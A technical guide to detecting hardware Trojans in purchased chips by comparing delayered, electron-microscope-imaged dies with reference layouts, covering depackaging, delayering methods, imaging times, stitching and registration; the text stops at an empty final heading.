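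If an independent laboratory examines the chip, using a layout it receives under a confidentiality agreement, the vendor takes no part in the examination. The operator must then trust the laboratory's skill and honesty, and still relies on the vendor for an authentic layout file. To test the laboratory, the operator can have the vendor change a few cells in the laboratory's copy of the layout, as Puschner and colleagues did, and see whether the laboratory finds the changes. Flashbots suggests a similar precaution, in which organizers include some chips that should fail, to catch careless inspectors.

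If the vendor or foundry refuses to release the full layout, it may agree to release a reduced one. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022), the public dataset from the experiment, shows what such a file can look like. It covers only the areas with standard cells, and gives each cell's outline and an anonymous label. Cells of the same type share a label, and filler cells are labelled as filler. With this information, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of their 40 changes.

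A reduced layout does not show how each cell should look, so the team had to take an example of each type from the chip's own images and compare the other cells with it. This works poorly for rare cells. Dorschel and colleagues found only three copies of one type on the 65 nm chip and two of another. An attacker could also evade the comparison by replacing every cell of one type, since the replacements could still match each other. The reduced file contains no wires, so the operator cannot use it to detect changes in the wiring. The operator also has to trust that the vendor derived the file from the real layout, unless an auditor with access to both confirms it.

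The operator can compare samples with each other without anyone's permission. It still has to trust the laboratory and assume that the attacker did not alter all the samples in the same way, which is a poor assumption if the foundry is the suspect. For an operator that buys enough chips to negotiate, the strongest choice is to have an independent laboratory compare the chip with the full layout, and a reduced layout is a reasonable fallback.

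None of these arrangements protects the operator from the vendor's design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses a state that does not trust another state's chip designer. Inspectors would have to verify that the chip, or at least the part that holds its security functions, matches the claimed design, and that the design has no backdoors.

### Openly inspectable designs

If the design were public, anyone could check it for backdoors and use it as a reference. Flashbots wants this for trusted execution environments, the parts of processors meant to keep programs and data secret even from the machine's operator. Complete openness would require a public layout, and therefore a foundry willing to publish its process design kit. The most advanced open kit that Flashbots lists is for SkyWater's 130 nm process. That process can differ from a 28 nm one by a factor of 20 in cost and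 five to ten in power or speed, so it is unsuitable for a competitive AI accelerator.

Flashbots also considers partly open designs. OpenTitan, for example, publishes much of its design but keeps the layout closed so that it can use better processes. Users can audit the public netlist to see what the circuit should do, but they need another way to check that the chip matches it. Flashbots proposes that the foundry give several verifiers access to the layout and the kit so that they can confirm that the layout follows from the netlist and that images of a chip match the layout. The images could then serve as a reference for other chips. One honest verifier might be enough to expose a false claim, although the foundry would choose the verifiers. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the verifiers, but would require a lot of computation. Foundries might also object to publishing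 images that closely resemble a confidential layout.

These remain proposals. Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* describes a fully open trusted execution environment as a flagship aim that will take time.

A chip's public design source can serve as a coarse reference even when its layout is not public. In March 2026, the hardware designer bunnie began taking orders for a board with the Baochip-1x, a small processor whose design source is mostly public (bunnie, 2026, *Our Campaign Has Launched!*). Owners can inspect the chip with infrared light, which passes through silicon. The designer explains on the bunnie studios blog that the infrared image shows the number of memory blocks, which owners can check against the source to rule out a hidden one.

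### The VE-FIDES project

VE-FIDES is a German government-funded project whose partners include Infineon, Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. Its main aim, according to Lippmann, Hatsch and colleagues in *VE-FIDES*, is to give electronic components fingerprints based on tiny, unavoidable manufacturing differences. A security chip would combine the fingerprints of the parts on a circuit board and check regularly that nobody had replaced one. The check would not reveal a Trojan that was in a chip from the start, because the manufacturer would have recorded that chip's fingerprint like any other.

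Physical inspection is meant to fill that gap. The project proposes comparing a chip's package, process design kit, manufacturing technology and layout shapes with those of its reference. Each comparison scores many features from 0 to 1, and the overall similarity is the average of these scores.

A plain average of the feature scores would hide a small Trojan. Puschner and colleagues changed ten of the 1,467,851 cells on their 28 nm chip. If each cell were one feature, scored 0 if changed and 1 otherwise, the similarity would be 0.999993. The project therefore also proposes a trust score that weights features by importance, but Lippmann and colleagues concede that the weights are hard to set. *Towards a Comprehensive System for Physical Hardware Inspection for Trust*, a later paper by Lippmann, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), ties the weights to the relevance and severity of each threat. A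 buyer who receives such a score also needs the list of individual mismatches, because a single exchanged cell can matter more than the average.

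## Opening the package and exposing the circuit

Once the buyer has chosen a reference, the laboratory can open the first part. Every step from then on permanently removes material. Kimura suggests in *Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* that preparation and imaging may be the most critical stages of the analysis, because mistakes in them carry through to the recovered netlist or layout.

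### Removing the package

Laboratories usually dissolve plastic packages with acid. Fuming nitric acid, a very concentrated form, removes the plastic but does little harm to the die because a protective layer seals its front. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) gives this protection as the reason laboratories typically choose acid over mechanical removal. Asadi's University of Florida lecture slides, *IC Reverse Engineering*, also list sulfuric acid and acid mixtures. The operator has to control the temperature, rinse off the acid and protect the bond wires, which an examiner may still want to inspect. If the wires are copper or silver, a microwave-driven plasma can remove the plastic without damaging them.

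Packages with a metal lid or heat sink need mechanical work first. Karadağ and colleagues describe milling off a lid that covers several dies. In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), researchers drilled the heat sink off a processor and then freed the die with fuming nitric acid. In many lidded packages the die lies face down on its solder bumps, so removing the lid exposes the back of the die. To start from the wiring, a laboratory still has to detach the die and turn it over.

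Karadağ and colleagues found no discussion of opening ceramic packages in the papers they surveyed. A buyer with ceramic parts should ask whether the laboratory has opened that kind of package before.

### Sacrificing a die for a cross-section

Laboratories often destroy one die to make a cross-section before trying to remove layers from another. The operator uses the cross-section to identify each layer's material and thickness, then chooses removal methods to suit.

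*A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021) reports layer thicknesses for a chip with 24 layers to image. The top metal layer was 2,225 nm thick, the four lowest metal layers were 136 to 175 nm, and the polysilicon layer that forms the transistor gates was 65 nm. Removing 100 nm too much would hardly matter at the top but would remove the gates at the bottom.

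### Working from the front or from the back

Front-side delayering starts at the top metal layer and works down to the transistors. The laboratory exposes a layer, photographs it, removes it and repeats. The pictures show each layer's wires and vias, so they can reveal a rerouted wire, an added or missing via, or a cut connection. At the bottom, they also show the cells. The drawback is that the laboratory reaches the smallest features last, after dozens of steps that may each have made the surface slightly less even.

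Backside thinning removes silicon from the underside until only a thin film, or none at all, covers the transistors. This gives the laboratory access to the cells and their contacts without disturbing the wiring. It can see logic added where the design has filler, and many substitutions of one cell for another, but it cannot see most of the wiring. The image from below would therefore still match the layout if someone had reconnected two unaltered cells in an upper metal layer.

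The importance of this blind spot is debatable. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, cite surveys of Trojan benchmarks (sample Trojans for research). In these surveys, only Trojans that make a chip wear out early, for example through a thinned wire, left no trace in the transistor layer. But the benchmarks reflect what researchers chose to build, and an attacker could change only the wiring, as designers do in a metal fix. Backside thinning alone is therefore not enough for a buyer who fears changes to the wiring.

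Backside work can also distinguish the two kinds of doped silicon (silicon with added impurities that determine how it conducts), which front-side work may not. In *Steps Toward Computational Guided Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits*, Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues told the two kinds apart by their brightness in images taken from the back. They say nobody had shown this to be possible on a die delayered from the front. Thinning can also leave the chip working, which allows electrical tests before the circuit is destroyed.

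A laboratory can combine the two kinds of evidence by thinning the die from the back, photographing the transistors and then continuing upward through the wiring. The laboratory reaches the smallest and densest layers first, while the surface is most even. This full process takes nearly as many steps as front-side delayering, so a buyer should ask at which layer a "backside analysis" will stop.

### Methods for removing material

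**Wet etching** dissolves material in a liquid. It is the cheapest method, according to Kimura, and can be highly selective, removing one material much faster than another. The operator can then dissolve a metal and stop at a layer that the liquid barely dissolves. However, most wet etchants work in all directions, so they also remove material from under features and from the sides of the die. Dissolved material can settle back onto the surface.

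**Mechanical milling** cuts away material with a rotating tool. It removes thick material quickly, but it leaves scratches, and keeping a large area even is difficult. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of automated inspection, describes polishing the surface afterward to make it shiny again, which is much slower than milling.

**Chemical-mechanical polishing** presses the die against a rotating pad with a slurry of fine particles and chemicals. It can remove metal and insulation together and leave the die's surface flat. Kimura considers it the method that needs the most operator skill and gives the least repeatable results. The particles also become a problem as features shrink, and Patel and colleagues warn that particles 50 nm across can destroy or cover an entire feature.

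**Reactive ion etching** exposes the die to a plasma in a vacuum chamber. The plasma reacts with the surface, and pumps remove the resulting gases. The etching can be selective and mostly downward, with an accuracy of tens of nanometers. The equipment costs far more than a wet bench, and copper can contaminate a chamber that a laboratory also needs for fabrication.

**Ion milling** knocks atoms off the surface with a beam of ions, usually argon. It works on any material. Douglass and Godin, engineers at the equipment maker Denton Vacuum, report that rates differ between materials by about a factor of two, compared with several orders of magnitude for chemical etching (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2023). In one experiment they tilted the sample until the ions struck at about 70 degrees, where aluminum and silicon dioxide eroded at the same rate. Their beam is 5 to 20 cm wide, so it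 covers a whole die at once. The right settings depend on the chip's materials and layout, so each new product takes some trial and error.

**Plasma focused ion beam** milling uses a narrower beam, usually of xenon ions, and often a gas that evens out the removal rates of metal and insulation. The instrument normally includes an SEM, so the operator can mill and inspect the sample without moving it. This allows more control, but the working area is small. Patel and colleagues give a maximum width of 1.85 mm for their instrument.

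Principe and colleagues used such an instrument on a 65 nm Opteron processor, milling each layer in 7 to 10 minutes. They exposed 800 by 800 micrometers (µm), about 0.2% of the 17 by 18 mm die. At the same rate, milling the entire die field by field would take about 56 to 80 hours per layer, even without overlap between fields.

### A front-side sequence and where it stopped working

Asadi gives a typical sequence for older chips with aluminum wiring. The operator polishes the protective top layer flat, removes silicon oxide by reactive ion etching until the metal stands out, and takes pictures. One liquid then dissolves the aluminum, and another dissolves the titanium beneath it. The operator polishes the oxide flat before the next round. A final wet etch exposes the doped areas of the silicon.

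Newer chips have copper wiring and much thinner layers. Patel and colleagues, from the research organization Battelle and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had to change methods several times as they removed the layers of their 45 nm chip from the top down. The table lists their steps, except those for the tungsten contacts and for one via layer that had nothing in the area of interest. V stands for the vias between two metal layers. Via and metal layers are both numbered upward from the transistors.

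| Layers | Thickness (nm) | How the team exposed them |
|---|---:|---|
| M11 (aluminum) | 2,225 | Polishing with diamond film |
| M10 to M5 (copper) | 175–1,200 | Polishing with fine silica particles |
| M4 to M1 (copper) | 136–175 | Polishing with a slurry made for copper |
| V9 to V2 (copper) | 115–1,600 | Dissolving the copper with ferric chloride |
| V1 (copper) | 115 | From the back, with a gas, an ion beam and ferric chloride |
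| Gates (polysilicon) | 65 | From the back, with a gas and an ion beam |
| Active silicon | 80 | From the back, with a gas and an ion beam |

The team changed the slurry at M4 because polishing with plain silica particles dragged the soft copper across the surface and joined wires that should have been separate. The new slurry contained a chemical that balanced the removal of copper against that of the insulation, and reduced the smearing.

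The front-side approach failed at V1 because the layer was so thin that the empty via holes barely stood out from the insulation, and tungsten contacts underneath showed through in the other type of electron image. The team instead mounted a die face down and thinned its silicon to about 70 µm. They removed the remaining silicon with xenon difluoride, a gas that attacks silicon but hardly affects silicon dioxide, so the etching stopped at an oxide layer built into this type of chip. They then used a plasma focused ion beam to remove about 50 nm at a time, which took 10 to 15 minutes per step, and checked the surface with the SEM after each step. When M1 appeared, they dissolved its copper and found the V1 vias intact behind a thin barrier of tantalum. They prepared an area of 0.05 square millimeters this way.

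### Two backside preparations

Puschner and colleagues prepared all four of their chips by milling away most of the silicon with a computer-controlled cutter, then etching the underside with choline hydroxide, a strong base that dissolves silicon much faster than silicon dioxide. After that, they imaged the dies with the SEM and found nearly all of their changes, so a fairly simple preparation can be enough to search for added and exchanged cells at nodes from 90 to 28 nm.

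Vashistha and colleagues worked on a smart card, which has a small die in thin epoxy resin. They cut out the die with a sharp blade, dissolved the resin with a few drops of fuming nitric acid, and washed the die with acetone and isopropyl alcohol. They then thinned it from the back with a VarioMill, a computer-controlled grinding and polishing machine that can leave 1 to 2 µm of silicon. A microscope's electrons can pass through silicon this thin, but not through the die's original thickness.

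Leaving a film of silicon avoids the risk that a chemical will attack the transistors, but the film has to be equally thick everywhere. This is difficult because a die is not flat, and it changes shape as it gets thinner. Principe and colleagues describe a packaged die 775 µm thick that bowed by 180 µm. By the time the machine had thinned the silicon to 25 µm, stresses had relaxed and the bow had shrunk to 125 µm. A flat cut through such a die would leave too much silicon in some places and destroy the circuit in others. The machine therefore measures the die's shape and thickness as it works and moves its polishing head along the curve.

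*Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques* (2019), a conference tutorial, distinguishes methods that thin the whole die, such as milling and grinding, from focused ion beams and laser-driven etching, which open a small window. A window may be enough for an engineer who knows where a fault lies, but an integrity check normally requires exposing the whole area of concern. The buyer should therefore ask the laboratory to state how much of the die it will expose.

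### Preparing a whole chip at 10 nm

In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) combined thinning with delayering from the back. They ground the silicon to less than 5 µm and inspected the doped regions with an SEM. They then used xenon difluoride to remove the remaining silicon down to the oxide-filled trenches that separate the transistors. Finally, they exposed the wiring one layer at a time by scanning an argon ion beam about 200 µm wide across the chip, using water vapor to make copper and oxide erode at the same rate.

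The gas also etched away the transistors' fins, leaving only the oxide around them. An analyst who needs to see the fins must use another die or another method.

The result is encouraging for chips made on recent nodes, but it comes mainly from employees of Varioscale, which makes the VarioMill. The overview image covers only 64 by 50 µm, too small an area to judge how even the surface was across the chip. The team also reports that areas with decoupling capacitors, which store charge to steady the supply voltage, eroded more slowly and kept remnants of the layer above. It attributes this to electric charge and has since added an electron source to neutralize it.

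### Keeping the surface flat and stopping in time

A surface is planar here if it runs parallel to the chip's layers. On a die 10 mm wide, a tilt of less than a thousandth of a degree is enough to make one edge lower than the other by the full thickness of the M1 layer in the chip that Patel and colleagues prepared. Polishing also wears down corners and edges faster than the center.

One remedy is to keep only the needed part of the die flat and let the rest become uneven. The researchers who took apart the x86 processor did this because they wanted only a block of permanent memory. They said that keeping the whole processor flat would have required a more controlled process and several months of work.

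The operator must also know when to stop, which is called endpoint detection. The safest method is to use an etch stop, a layer the chemical does not attack, such as the tantalum barrier or the oxide described above. Without one, the operator has to watch the surface. Insulation changes color under an ordinary microscope as it gets thinner. An SEM gives a closer view but takes longer.

Removal with an ion beam can be monitored continuously because the atoms the beam knocks loose can be identified. Douglass and Godin use a mass spectrometer, which sorts charged atoms by mass. The copper signal rises at each metal layer, so on a chip with seven copper layers the operator can program the machine to stop at the third rise, which marks M5. DiBattista and colleagues instead measure the ultraviolet light the surface emits under the beam, at 250 nm for silicon oxide and 325 nm for copper and tungsten.

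When a wide beam etches the whole die at once, the signal is an average across the die, so it can indicate that most of the die has reached M5 while one corner is still covered. The laboratory should therefore also check images from the center and all four corners before photographing the whole layer.

The thickness of the remaining silicon is the measurement that matters for thinned dies. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) gives a range of about 0.5 to 1.5 µm after mechanical thinning, and proposes measuring the thickness inside the microscope so that an ion beam can correct uneven areas.

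### What preparation damage looks like

Residue from the layer above appears as patches of different brightness and can distort the shapes beneath. It also tends to collect charge under the electron beam, which degrades the image further. Over-etching thins wires or makes them stop abruptly, and it removes vias, so the damage can look like a deliberately cut connection. Smeared copper can look like an added connection.

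If the surface is tilted, one image shows two layers, with the wires of one fading out toward one side as those of the next appear. Scratches run across many cells in a line. Dust appears as irregular spots that hide what is beneath them. In the images from Puschner and colleagues, dust or debris caused false alarms at 161 of 3.4 million cells. *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, an article from CASA, the team's research center in Bochum, reports that imaging in a clean room should raise the detection rate.

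The shape of a defect often indicates its origin. A scratch or stain usually crosses cell boundaries, whereas an exchanged cell fits into its row. Shape does not help with a single missing via, which could be an alteration or the result of a few seconds too long in the etchant. The analyst can tell which only by examining the same place on another die.

### Spare samples

For this reason, and because preparation can fail entirely, one part is rarely enough. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* notes that a single scratch from laboratory dust can ruin a sample. Vashistha and colleagues say that full reverse engineering takes tens of chips, many of which the laboratory uses up while working out the right recipe. Backside thinning has fewer steps and should waste fewer chips, but the laboratory still needs parts for the cross-section and for practice.

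The practice parts can come from outside the suspect delivery if they have the same design and process, so the buyer can save the suspect parts for the actual examination. At least one suspect part should stay unopened until the analysts have reviewed the images, so that they can check unexplained differences on it.

If only one accelerator in a delivery was tampered with, a spare cannot replace it. Over-etching the altered block would destroy the evidence, and the next accelerator would show no tampering. The contract should therefore require the laboratory to check and store the images of each layer before removing it, and to report damaged areas as not inspected.

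## Imaging the die with an electron microscope

After exposing a layer, the laboratory images it with the SEM. The operator chooses the beam voltage, the detector, the pixel size, the dwell time (how long the beam spends on each pixel) and the field of view (the area each image covers). These settings determine what the images show and how long it takes to image a layer, which can range from an hour to several months.

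### How an image forms

The beam moves across the surface line by line while a detector measures how many electrons come off the sample at each point, which sets the brightness of the corresponding pixel. The microscope measures one pixel at a time, so imaging a large area takes a long time.

Backscattered electrons, one of two kinds useful for imaging the die, are electrons from the beam that bounce back out of the sample. Heavy atoms send back more of them than light atoms do, so copper and tungsten look bright against dark silicon dioxide. Karadağ and colleagues report that researchers prefer backscattered electrons for metal layers because of this contrast.

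The beam knocks secondary electrons out of the sample's own atoms. These electrons have little energy, so only those released very close to the surface escape. More escape at an edge than from a flat area, so the image shows fine relief. Secondary electrons are therefore well suited to imaging polysilicon transistor gates, which would barely stand out in a backscattered image because they contain the same element as the silicon beneath them.

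### Choosing the settings

A higher beam voltage drives electrons deeper into the sample, which helps when backside thinning has left a film of silicon over the transistors. According to simulations in *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance*, backscattered electrons return from depths of up to about 1 µm in silicon at 15 kV and about 4 µm at 30 kV. In a test on a thinned chip, most of the circuit in one area became visible at about 21 kV. The simulated depth at that voltage is 2 µm, and a separate instrument measured an average of 2.2 µm of silicon there. On another die, an Intel processor, the remaining silicon varied from 3 to 6.5 µm, so even 30 kV would probably have left parts of the circuit hidden.

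A high voltage also blurs small features, because the electrons spread sideways as well as down, and it makes structures from other layers show through. Vashistha and colleagues imaged their smart card chip from the back and could see the doped regions at 5 kV, and polysilicon and metal as well at 10 kV. For a metal layer that is already exposed, the operator will usually want a voltage low enough that the layers beneath it don't show.

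Increasing the dwell time, which is how long the beam stays on each pixel, reduces noise. A beam current of 0.1 nanoamperes delivers about 6,200 electrons to a pixel in 10 µs, but this number varies randomly. The relative variation shrinks with the square root of the count, so halving the noise takes four times as long. Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) warn in *SAMSEM*, a study of software that traces wires in chip images, that noise can make separate neighboring wires look connected. A very long dwell time, however, can let charge build up on the insulation and distort the image.

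A stronger beam delivers more electrons in the same time, which reduces noise, but the electrons repel each other and widen the spot, which blurs the image. Trampert, Bourghorbel and colleagues (2018), in *How should a fixed budget of dwell time be spent*, raised the current from 0.1 to 0.8 nanoamperes and found that the blurring outweighed the reduction in noise. Their sample was mouse brain tissue, and the best current depends on the microscope, but chip laboratories face the same trade-off.

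The pixels have to be small compared with the narrowest gap between features. In SMIC's N+3 process, the gaps between the lowest wires are about 10 nm wide, so only two or three 4 nm pixels fit in each gap. But making the pixels much smaller than the beam spot increases imaging time without revealing more detail.

The width of the field of view is the pixel size multiplied by the number of pixels across the image. Gehrmann and colleagues describe images of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels or more as typical. At 10 nm per pixel, 10,000 pixels cover 100 µm. A larger field means fewer images to join, but distortion tends to increase toward the edges.

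Karadağ and colleagues note that the best settings differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip. The laboratory should therefore find its own settings on a practice die. If the reference is another chip, the laboratory should photograph both chips with the same settings, so that differences between the images come from the chips.

### The time needed for one layer

The minimum time follows from the number of pixels:

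time = (area ÷ pixel area) × dwell time

Vashistha and colleagues published imaging times for a die 1.5 mm square, using images of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. Each image contains about 4.19 million pixels and takes 13.4 seconds at a dwell time of 3.2 µs per pixel. The table compares their published times at this dwell time with times calculated from the formula.

| Field width | Pixel size | Images | Calculated time | Published time |
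|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,500 µm | 732 nm | 1 | 13.4 s | 14 s |
| 500 µm | 244 nm | 9 | 2 min 1 s | 2 min 5 s |
| 100 µm | 49 nm | 225 | 50 min 20 s | 52 min 5 s |
| 20 µm | 9.8 nm | 5,625 | 20 h 58 min | 21 h 42 min |

The published times are about 3.5% longer, perhaps because the beam takes time to return at the end of each line. Narrowing the field from 100 to 20 µm makes the pixels one fifth as wide, so imaging the die takes 25 times as many pixels and 25 times as long.

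Each published time in the table also equals the time for one image multiplied by the number of images. The researchers therefore seem to have left out the overlap between images and the time the stage takes to move the sample. Including both gives:

number of images = area ÷ (field width × (1 − overlap))²

time = number of images × (pixels per image × dwell time + overhead per image)

If neighboring images overlap by 10% of their width and each move takes two seconds, imaging the die with 20 µm fields takes about 6,940 images and nearly 30 hours instead of 21. Larger images with the same pixel size would reduce the number of moves.

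The formula underestimates some of the other published times. At 10 µs per pixel, three of the four are about twice as long as calculated, and the paper does not explain why. A buyer should treat the calculated time as a minimum and ask the laboratory to time a few images on the instrument it will use.

A square centimeter imaged at 4 nm per pixel contains 6.25 trillion pixels. Even at 1 µs per pixel, imaging one layer would take 72 days and produce about 6 terabytes of data at one byte per pixel.

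The upper layers of a chip are much coarser. On the Helio G99, the pitch is about 40 nm in the lowest metal layer and 850 nm in the ninth. At ten pixels per pitch and 1 µs per pixel, imaging a square centimeter would take 72 days for the lowest layer and under four hours for the ninth. Nearly all the microscope time therefore goes into the few layers closest to the transistors. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that the contact layer costs 16 times as much to image as a metal layer because it needs higher magnification. Pixels one quarter as wide would account for that factor.

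### Stitching images into a layer

The software that stitches the tiles together starts with local alignment, which uses the overlap between neighboring tiles to find their relative position. Some programs slide one tile over the other and score the match at each position, while others look for distinctive points that appear in both.

Repeated patterns make stitching difficult. A row of parallel wires looks the same after a shift of one pitch, so the software can match each wire to its neighbor. The seam will look perfect, but every wire that crosses it will connect to the wrong continuation. Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues describe several remedies in *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*. Their software takes matching points from all parts of the overlap, so that one dust spot or repetitive block cannot dominate the alignment. It also raises the contrast until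 polishing marks between the wires become visible. These marks make good landmarks because they do not repeat.

A wide overlap between tiles gives more landmarks but takes longer to photograph. Zhang and colleagues had to keep their overlap small, and found that stage drift, charging and positioning errors sometimes left too few matching points. An accurate stage helps because the software can use its position readings to work out roughly where each tile belongs. Asadi describes using positions measured with a laser interferometer. *Perfecting Large Area, High Resolution SEM Imaging with 3D-Stitching* (2016) proposes combining the SEM with the accuracy and stability of an electron-beam lithography machine, which draws fine patterns on wafers.

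Even good local matches leave small errors that add up. A row of 75 tiles has 74 seams. If each seam is off by one 10 nm pixel, the far end of the row will typically be out of place by about 86 nm if the errors point in random directions, and by 740 nm if they all point the same way. Either error is enough to put a via on the wrong wire in a dense layer.

Global alignment reduces this accumulated error by adjusting many tiles together. Zhang and colleagues choose the tile positions that minimize a sum with two parts:

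sum over neighboring tiles of [weight × (disagreement with the measured offset)²] + β × sum over tiles of [(distance from the reference position)²]

The weight is the number of matching points that the two tiles share, and β sets how strongly known reference points hold the tiles in place. The method spreads the remaining error over the whole layer, so small misfits persist at many seams. It only moves and rotates whole tiles, so it cannot correct a tile that was distorted during scanning. A false match with many points can also pull correct tiles out of position.

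Their microscope takes dozens of tiles at once in a fixed arrangement, which helps the software catch false matches. All the tiles from one exposure should be displaced by the same amount relative to the next exposure. If most of the displacements agree, the software corrects the exceptions. If there is no majority, it leaves the images out and has the microscope take them again, which is possible only while the layer still exists. Zhang and colleagues show examples of stitched images but publish no rate of stitching errors, so a buyer should ask the laboratory for its own error rate.

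### Stacking the layers

To follow a connection from one layer to the next, the software also has to align the stitched images of the layers. Karadağ and colleagues describe how it marks matching anchor points in adjacent layers and warps one image until the points line up. Vias make natural anchor points because each one has to meet a wire above and below. Asadi's slides recommend using the via layers to recalculate distortion across the whole chip.

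Between the anchor points, the alignment is an estimate. If it is off by half a pitch, a via may appear to touch two wires or none. Alignment errors tend to shift all the vias in an area in the same direction, whereas a deliberate change usually affects one connection. An analyst who finds a suspicious connection should therefore check whether the surrounding vias are also displaced and whether the connection lies on a seam. The laboratory should keep the original tiles for this check, because stitching and warping can hide the cause.

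### Microscopes with many beams

Multi-beam microscopes scan many parts of the surface at once, with a separate detector channel for each beam. Each beam can stay weak and narrow, which avoids the blurring that a single strong beam would cause.

The German manufacturer ZEISS sells a 91-beam electron microscope, the MultiSEM 706. ZEISS says it can image one square centimeter at 3.5 nm per pixel in about three hours, producing about 3 terabytes of data per hour. The time and data rate are consistent if each pixel takes one byte. ZEISS also advertises more than 4 billion pixels in under a second for a single field, but that is over five times the average rate over the three hours, so the three-hour figure is a better basis for planning.

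A three-hour scan allows each beam at most 0.12 µs per pixel, about 1/27 of the dwell time in the table above, so much of the speed comes from moving the beams quickly. A single beam would take 11 days at that dwell time and about 300 days at 3.2 µs per pixel. The shorter dwell time also makes the image noisier unless the current per beam is higher.

Stage movement matters more when scanning is so fast. In *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research*, two ZEISS employees, Eberle and Zeidler (2018), report that an older 61-beam instrument imaged about 3 square millimeters of brain tissue in 20 minutes, capturing 492 fields, or one every 2.4 seconds. *Large Volume Electron Microscopy and Neural Microcircuit Analysis* gives a scan time of 1.3 seconds per field for such an instrument, which suggests that stage movement and other overhead took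 nearly half the time.

*A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) describes a ZEISS prototype that recorded 1.7 billion pixels of a delayered graphics processor in 0.6 seconds, at 5 nm per pixel. At that rate, scanning a square centimeter would take about 24 minutes, not counting overlap and stage movement.

The main drawback of multi-beam imaging is lower image quality. *Large Volume Electron Microscopy and Neural Microcircuit Analysis* gives a resolution of 4 nm for the 61-beam instrument, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 nm for a single-beam SEM. The instrument detects only secondary electrons, so the laboratory loses the backscattered contrast it would normally prefer for metal layers. The images can also have lower contrast and show surface contamination. Zhang and colleagues still extracted metal wiring from multi-beam images after enhancing the contrast.

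### Measuring fewer pixels

A laboratory without a multi-beam instrument can save time by measuring less and letting software improve the picture. Trampert and colleagues compared three ways to spend an average of 10 µs per pixel:

- scan every pixel for 10 µs and remove the noise with software
- scan pixels twice as wide for 40 µs each and let software sharpen the image
- scan a random quarter of the pixels for 40 µs each and let software fill in the rest

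Random sampling with the best reconstruction program gave the closest match to a high-quality image. The other two approaches did not consistently improve on a plain 10 µs scan. However, the researchers simulated the random scan by deleting pixels from a slow scan, apparently the same one used as the standard for comparison. This would have given random sampling an advantage.

Measuring a quarter of the pixels takes more than a quarter of the time because the beam still has to travel between the scattered points, as *Compressed Sensing of Scanning Transmission Electron Microscopy (STEM) on Non-Rectangular Scans* (2018) points out. Trampert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a working SEM that achieved a threefold saving with acceptable images.

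Sparse sampling is a poor choice for an integrity check. Asadi shows an image made from 20% of the original data, but the software estimated the other 80% from the surrounding data and from assumptions about likely patterns. A via five pixels across covers about 20 pixels. If the microscope samples 20% of pixels at random, the chance that it misses the whole via is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1.2%. Among a million vias, it would miss about 12,000 completely, and the software could draw a normal via where an attacker had removed one. The method is safer for finding block boundaries or choosing where to look more closely.

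### Imaging selected regions or layers

*Intelligent microscopy* follows this approach. The microscope scans the whole area coarsely, software picks out targets, and a second scan photographs only those in detail. *EVHA* aims to scan a 22 nm chip 4 mm square in less than a day, though it has not measured this. A full scan at 10 nm and 3.2 µs per pixel would take about six days. The first scan has to find every place that matters. If it picks out only empty-looking areas where someone might have added logic, for example, it will miss two similar cells that were swapped elsewhere.

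The buyer can also choose in advance which region to image. Imaging time is proportional to area, so a block of one square millimeter takes about a hundredth as long as a square centimeter. A data-center operator might select the block that checks firmware signatures. The operator must know where that block is, and the images will not show wires and logic elsewhere that could bypass it.

Leaving out the coarse upper layers saves little microscope time, though it does avoid the work of preparing them for imaging. Leaving out the lowest layers saves far more time, but the images will then lack the cells and the densest wiring. The contract should state the layers, areas and pixel size to be imaged, and the laboratory should deliver a map of everything it photographed at that resolution.

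## Comparing the images with the layout

The laboratory now has a large stitched picture of the exposed layer and a layout file that lists cells or shapes by their coordinates. Software has to match each point in the picture to the corresponding point in the file, then check whether the two agree. Some methods compare the picture with a reference picture pixel by pixel. Others crop each cell from the picture and check whether it looks like the cell type named in the file.

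### Lining up the picture and the file

Specialists call this step registration. Puschner and colleagues first read the layout file with gdspy, a free software library. Their program records each cell's label and the rectangle it occupies. Labels that contain the word "FILL" mark filler cells. Stitching software, such as NIST's free program MIST, provides the position of each tile in the picture.

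The picture and the layout file rarely have the same orientation. A picture taken from the back is a mirror image of the layout, and the die may also have been rotated under the microscope. In one of the team's examples, the picture was both mirrored and rotated by 90 degrees. Filler cells look darker than logic cells, so an analyst can find the right orientation by matching the pattern of filler cells in the picture to their positions in the file.

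Shifting, scaling and rotating the layout would be enough if the stitched picture had perfectly square corners. Stitching errors had turned it into a slight trapezoid, so the team used a perspective transformation, the correction that straightens a photograph of a page taken at an angle. It converts a position (x, y) in the layout to a position (x′, y′) in the picture:

x′ = (ax + by + c) ÷ (gx + hy + 1)

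y′ = (dx + ey + f) ÷ (gx + hy + 1)

Four points that the analyst can identify in both the image and the layout, such as the corners of the cell area, are enough to calculate the eight constants. If g and h are zero, parallel lines stay parallel. Small nonzero values allow one side of the area to be longer than the opposite side, as in a trapezoid.

A single transformation for the whole picture cannot correct an error that affects only a few tiles. The average cell on the 28 nm chip, counting fillers, covers about 0.66 square micrometers, the area of a square 0.8 µm wide. If the alignment is off by that much in some region, the software will compare each cell there with its neighbor's label. This failure is easy to recognize because nearly every cell in the region will mismatch. Smaller errors cut off the edge of a cell, so the software includes a small margin around each rectangle.

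### Comparing pixel by pixel

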